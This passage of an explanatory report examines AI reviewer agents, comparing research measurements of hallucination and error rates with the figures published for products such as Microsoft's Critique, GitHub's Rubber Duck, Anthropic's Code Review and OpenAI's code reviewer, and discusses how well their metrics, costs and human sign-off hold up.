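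When the researchers removed the critique agent, the ROUGE-L score fell from 0.38 to 0.33. A program calculates ROUGE-L from the longest sequence of words that a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary. Neither people nor a model judged this comparison. Changing "approved" to "rejected" would reverse a sentence's meaning but barely lower its ROUGE-L.

Even this result is uncertain. The paper's main results list 0.33 as the complete system's ROUGE-L and 0.38 as its ROUGE-1, which counts shared single words. The comparison without the critique agent may therefore be mislabeled.

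Three people rated the summaries for factual accuracy, giving the complete system 4.5 out of 5 and a single fine-tuned model 3.8, but they did not rate a version without the critique agent. In *AgenticSum* (2026), 23 people compared a plain model's clinical summaries with revised versions, but the revising system also filtered the input, so this comparison doesn't isolate the reviewer's effect either.

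Hallucination in summaries is hard to measure because a good summary draws conclusions. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) examined notes that a model wrote from 100 doctor-patient conversations. A model judge that accepted only literal statements from the conversation reported a hallucination rate of 35.2%, while human annotators put it at 10.4%. When the judge was instructed to allow reasonable clinical inferences, it reported a rate of 9.1%.

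If the literal judge had been a reviewer, at least 70% of its objections would have been to statements that people accepted. The revised instructions brought the average rate close to the human one, but two judges can report similar rates and still object to different sentences. If a developer changed a reviewer's criteria between the "before" and "after" measurements, the measured hallucination rate could also fall sharply even if the notes stayed the same.

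### Rates before and after

The table gives one or two results from each experiment that bears directly on review. The figures for cardiology and for the terminal agents' wrong solutions are estimates calculated above from the published counts and averages.

| Task | What the reviewer could consult | Rate before | Rate after | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts about an invented artist (Kwartler and colleagues) | Nothing | Not measured | Not measured; Llama3-70b revised 86% of posts | Not measured |
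| Spotting false citations, Claude Opus 4.7 (*HALLMARK*) | Nothing | Not measured | Not measured; caught 90.6% | 15.4% |
| Spotting false citations, program then Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*HALLMARK*) | Publication databases | Not measured | Not measured; caught 99.0% | 3.7% |
| Exam explanations, GPT-5.4-mini panel (Jang and colleagues) | Other agents' answers | 15.3% of claims | 13.1% | Not measured |
| Exam explanations, Llama-3.2-3B panel (Jang and colleagues) | Other agents' answers | 29.7% of claims | 32.6% | Not measured |
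| Web links, GPT-5.1 (Rao and colleagues) | Link checker | 16.0% of links | 0.6% | Not measured |
| Machine learning papers (Woo and colleagues) | Code, results and logs | Not measured | Not measured | Rate not measured; 24.8% of flags were wrong |
| Command-line tasks, self-verification (Luo and colleagues) | The agent's own tests | About 69% of solutions wrong | About 43% | At most 10% |
| Simulated patients, prompt only (*VeriSim*) | No database | 24.2% of replies | 17.8% | No figure |
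| Simulated patients, with lookups (*VeriSim*) | Medical database | 24.2% of replies | 6.7% | No figure |
| Cardiology answers (Masimov and colleagues) | Guideline passages | About 4.9% of claims | About 3.4% | About 2% |
| Meeting summaries (Sonali and colleagues) | Meeting transcript | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |

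## Reviewer agents in commercial products

Companies that sell reviewer agents usually publish different figures from the ones researchers measure. A company can count the comments its reviewer posts and see which ones users act on, but it rarely knows which work contained errors before the review. None of the figures below compares hallucination rates before and after review.

### Microsoft's Critique

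Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, includes an agent called Researcher that searches the web and a company's files and writes long reports with citations. In March 2026 Microsoft added Critique, which uses one model to write and another to review. Microsoft says GPT writes the draft and Claude makes a second pass over it.

According to Microsoft's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), the reviewer checks that sources are reputable and suit the subject, that the report covers the whole request, and that every key claim has a precise citation to a reliable source. The citation requirement is aimed at the extrinsic hallucinations discussed in earlier sections.

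The reviewer then writes an improved version of the report, so the reviewer isn't critique-only, even though Microsoft says it shouldn't become "a second author". One advantage is that the drafting model can't ignore the critique, as the executor in Yang and colleagues' pipeline usually did. But Microsoft describes no further check on the rewritten report, and rewriting introduced new errors in the cardiology experiment.

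Microsoft tested Critique on DRACO, a set of 100 research tasks that Perplexity, an AI search company, adapted from its users' requests. Experts wrote the grading criteria for each task, and a language model judges whether a report meets them. Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points above Perplexity Deep Research, the best system in *DRACO* (2026). Microsoft used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Perplexity's system had scored 50.4 with that judge, so Researcher's score was about 57.4.

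That lead is weak evidence of the reviewer's effect, because the two products also differ in their search tools, instructions and models. *DRACO*, which tested whole systems, cautions that it is hard to attribute a score to any one part.

Microsoft's comparison with its own single-model Researcher is more informative. Critique raised scores by 3.33 points for breadth and depth of analysis, 3.04 for presentation and 2.58 for factual accuracy. The improvement was statistically significant in eight of the ten subject areas, but not for academic questions or searches for a single hard-to-find fact.

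If Microsoft measured these gains on DRACO's usual scale of 0 to 100 for each category, Critique accounts for less than half of the 7.0-point lead. The overall score is roughly a weighted average of the categories, so it can't have risen by much more than 3.33 points. Without a reviewer, Researcher would still have led Perplexity's system by more than 3 points.

The factual accuracy score measures coverage of required facts as well as hallucination. Each task has an average of 20.5 factual accuracy criteria, of which 20.1 reward the report for stating a required fact and only 0.4 penalise it for a specific fault. A report can therefore score higher by adding facts that the draft left out, while an invented statement lowers the score in this category only if the experts anticipated it. If all the criteria counted equally, 2.58 points would equal about one more required fact in every two reports.

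It is also unclear how much mixing models helped. As in Song's experiment, the second model may simply be stronger, and a second pass by GPT might have helped as much.

The size of Microsoft's lead may also depend on the judge. Perplexity's system scored 50.4 with GPT-5.2 as the judge, 70.5 with Gemini 3 Pro and 75.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. All three judges ranked the top systems in the same order, which suggests that Microsoft would still lead with a different judge, though perhaps not by 7.0 points. Newer models have higher published scores. Steel.dev's table lists 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, but that score comes from a different judge, so it can't be compared with these.

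Microsoft released a second feature, Council, at the same time. A GPT model and a Claude model each write a full report without seeing the other's, and a third model summarises where the reports agree and differ. This prevents one report's framing from influencing the other, but the user has to decide which report to believe.

Critique is still in preview. Microsoft's *Critique in Researcher* (2026), a roadmap entry last updated in August, gives December 2026 as the planned date for general release.

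### GitHub's Rubber Duck

GitHub, a site where developers store and discuss code, takes the opposite approach to what the reviewer is allowed to do. Its command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, can consult a critic called Rubber Duck, named after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck to find the flaw in it.

GitHub's critic, Rubber Duck, always comes from a different model family than the main agent. When GitHub introduced it as an experiment in April 2026, GPT-5.4 reviewed the work of Claude models. In May, GitHub added a Claude critic for sessions run by GPT models and began using GPT-5.5 to review Claude. GitHub made Rubber Duck generally available on June 2 (GitHub, 2026).

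According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the critic can read the code but can't edit files or run commands that change anything. For each problem, it describes the impact, recommends a fix and labels the problem as blocking, non-blocking or a suggestion. The main agent decides what to do with the feedback, including whether to act on blocking issues.

GitHub instructs the main agent to consult the critic at set points:

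- after planning a substantial change, before writing any code
- during or after a complex piece of work
- after writing tests, before running them
- when it keeps failing or gets unexpected results

GitHub expects reviews of plans to help most, because a bad decision is easiest to correct before the agent has built on it. However, the main agent judges which changes are substantial, so if it mistakes a risky change for a simple one, it may never request a review unless the user tells it to. The user also sees the main agent's summary instead of the full critique, so a valid objection that the agent misunderstood could be hard to notice.

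GitHub tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult problems from real software projects. It compared Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, the same model with GPT-5.4 as its critic, and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Adding the critic closed 74.7% of the gap between the two Claude models:

share of gap closed = (Sonnet with critic − Sonnet alone) / (Opus alone − Sonnet alone)

Closing 74.7% of the gap can be a large or small improvement, depending on how wide the gap is. Suppose Sonnet alone solves 50 problems in 100. It would have to solve about 3 more if Opus solves 54, or about 15 more if Opus solves 70.

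Another of GitHub's results suggests that the gap between Sonnet and Opus was small. On hard problems, which involve at least three files and would normally take 70 or more steps, Sonnet scored 3.8% higher with the critic. GitHub says the critic tends to help more on hard problems than on others. If the 3.8% is in percentage points, the gain across all problems was probably smaller, which would put the whole gap below about 5 points (3.8 / 0.747).

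The gain was 4.8% on the hardest problems, which GitHub identified across three trials. If GitHub picked them because Sonnet had failed them in those same trials, part of this gain may be luck, because Sonnet would solve some of them on a fresh attempt even without a critic.

GitHub attributes the benefit to using a critic from a second model family, but it reports no test in which another Claude model reviewed Sonnet's work. Any competent reviewer could therefore have produced the gain. GitHub also reports no score for GPT-5.4 working alone, and that model might have solved as many problems as the pair did.

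In one of GitHub's examples, the critic caught a fault in an agent's scheduler design, which would have started and then exited immediately without running any jobs. In another, it caught a loop that overwrote the same entry each time it ran, which removed three of the four search categories from every query. The loop raised no error, and a glance at the code would not have revealed the fault. The examples don't show how often the critic finds such faults, or how often it reports faults that don't exist.

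### Anthropic's Code Review

Rubber Duck advises an agent that is still working, whereas Anthropic's Code Review examines a finished pull request. Anthropic launched it for business customers in March 2026, after using it for months on nearly all of its own code. In October, the documentation still described it as a research preview.

Several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A verification step then checks each suspected bug against how the code behaves and discards false alarms. Finally, the program removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

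Anthropic designed the review to be advisory. It always ends with a neutral result, so it can't block a merge. A customer who wants to block merges has to build that check using the counts of severe findings. If a review crashes or times out, the result is also neutral, but its title shows that the review failed. Developers can therefore tell a failed review from a clean one, which Tanveer's program could not do.

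Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's pull requests receiving substantive review comments has risen from 16% to 54%. Anthropic's engineers were each producing three times as much code as a year earlier, and the company says that reviewers were only skimming many changes. The increase is good evidence that more changes now get a close reading. But the figure counts comments, so a reviewer that commented on every change would score 100% even if its comments were wrong.

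Anthropic also reports that engineers marked less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. This is encouraging, but the false-positive rate could be higher, because engineers who ignore a wrong finding don't mark it. For example, if engineers check only 100 of 1,000 findings and mark 8 as incorrect, 0.8% of all findings are marked, even though 8% of the checked findings were wrong.

Even if engineers had judged every finding, the result would be the reviewer's precision, not its false-rejection rate. It also wouldn't show how many bugs the reviewer missed, because engineers can judge only the findings it reported.

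Anthropic reports findings on 84% of changes with more than 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 problems, and on 31% of changes with fewer than 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. That is fewer than 0.75 problems per 100 lines on the large changes and more than 1 per 100 on the small ones. Large changes may contain more routine code, or the reviewer may miss more problems in them.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a bug that got past several human and automated reviews, as well as tests. In March 2026, Anthropic changed Claude Code to clear the model's old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after an hour away. Because of the bug, the program kept clearing it for the rest of the session, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive.

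Anthropic later ran Code Review on the same pull requests, with access to all the code needed to understand them. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. This was easier than the original task because Anthropic already knew which changes to examine. The result still suggests that a reviewer's recall depends on both its model and how much of the surrounding code it is given.

### Why OpenAI prefers precision to recall

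OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall from its code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*. Developers bypass a tool that is slow or noisy, and a reviewer they ignore doesn't help them catch bugs.

They want a comment to be worth more than it costs. If p is the probability that the comment is correct, its expected value is

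p × (cost saved) − (cost of checking) − (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm)

This is positive when

p > (cost of checking + cost of a false alarm) / (cost saved + cost of a false alarm)

Suppose a developer needs 5 minutes to check a comment, and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching the bug saves an hour, the comment is worth posting when it is at least 21% likely to be correct (15/70). If catching it saves ten hours, 2.5% is enough (15/610). A comment about a typo that saves only 5 minutes isn't worth posting even if it is certainly correct.

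The formula therefore justifies preferring precision mainly for minor problems. Under it, a severe bug is worth reporting even when the reviewer is quite unsure. The product partly reflects this, since the reviewer flags only problems in the top two priority levels, according to OpenAI's *Codex code review in GitHub*. Customers can change what counts as a priority.

OpenAI makes the opposite choice when it trains models to write code. Trębacz and colleagues want the automated checks that grade a model's attempts to catch as many errors as possible. False alarms matter less during training because they don't use up a developer's time.

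Precision and recall can improve together. When GPT-5 could see only the changed lines, it found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole project and run code, it caught more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Special training improved its performance further.

OpenAI measures its reviewer in everyday use mainly by how often a comment leads the author to change the code, which happened after 52.7% of comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on code written by people.

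These percentages are closer to measuring how often authors act on comments than how often the comments are correct. An author might ignore a correct comment because the problem is minor, or accept a wrong one because the fix is harmless. The figure could be lower for Codex's code because the same underlying model wrote and reviewed it, and so misses the same errors in both roles, but authors may also treat an agent's code differently from their own. Trębacz and colleagues consider the reviewer similarly effective on code written by Codex and by people.

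They also measured recall, using problems that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. The new reviewer caught a large share of the severe ones even with only a small fraction of the tokens used to write the code. With fewer tokens, recall fell faster on Codex's code than on code written by people. The test contained only known bugs, so the true recall is unknown.

The reviewer may now be weaker than the agents it checks. According to OpenAI's November 2026 price list, code review uses GPT-5.3-Codex, but customers can use the much newer GPT-6.2 Astra to write the code. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a weaker reviewer made a stronger model's work worse. That risk is smaller here because Codex changes the code only if someone asks it to, but a weaker model may miss more of a stronger model's mistakes.

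### Who has the last word

| Product | Who has the last word | Main published measure | Time and price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Critique | The reviewer, which writes the final report | Score on DRACO | Requires a Copilot licence |
| GitHub's Rubber Duck | The agent under review | Problems solved on SWE-Bench Pro | Some delay and extra model use |
| Anthropic's Code Review | The people who merge the change | Changes with comments; findings marked incorrect | About 20 minutes and $15 to $25 per review |
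| OpenAI's code reviewer | The people who merge the change | Comments that lead to a code change | Charged by tokens or included in a plan |

A reviewer's mistakes do the most direct harm in Critique, where they go straight into the report. In Rubber Duck, the main agent can reject a bad critique, but it can just as easily reject a good one, and the experiments on uptake give little reason to trust its choice. A person decides what to do with the two code reviewers' findings, which protects against false alarms but catches missed bugs only if that person still reads the code. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

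Anthropic has since begun to let Claude approve some changes itself. When it launched Code Review, the company said that approving a change was "still a human call". In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Ship* announced a service in which Claude reviews pull requests, fixes them and approves those that a team's policy allows. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports the company's warning that the service may "miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues". The same warning would apply to Code Review, but a bug that Claude Ship misses could enter the product without anyone having read the change.

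The team that builds Claude Code has a more useful measure for this kind of decision. Osmani, Lunt and Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, say that the team aims for the least human review time that doesn't increase incidents or reverts (changes that developers later undo). Unlike comment counts, incidents and reverts show some of the bugs that every reviewer missed, though the measure is incomplete because some bugs take months to appear. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) adds that whether a person must approve a change depends on its risk.

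### What review costs

Anthropic's price of $15 to $25 per review is an average, and larger changes cost more. The total also depends on how often reviews run. A team that opens 100 pull requests a month would pay about $1,500 to $2,500 if Code Review ran once on each, or about $7,500 to $12,500 if it ran five times on each as developers updated their code. Customers can set a monthly limit, after which Code Review skips further reviews and leaves a comment saying so.

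OpenAI's reviews seem to be much cheaper. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Codex Pricing* listed a $20 monthly plan with 20 to 50 code reviews every five hours, though weekly limits could also apply. Business customers pay by the token, at 43.75 credits per million tokens read and 350 per million written. A review that read 200,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 would use about 12 credits. Auto-review, which checks whether an action is safe, is free for customers who sign in with a ChatGPT account.

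The price difference doesn't show which reviewer finds more bugs, because the companies haven't published recall on the same code. Some are nevertheless selling more agents per review. *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GitHub now offers a top tier that combines the findings of eight agents. In OpenAI's test, using more tokens on a review mostly reduced false alarms instead of finding more of the known bugs. But that test used a single reviewer, and several agents that each look for a different kind of problem might find bugs that it would miss.
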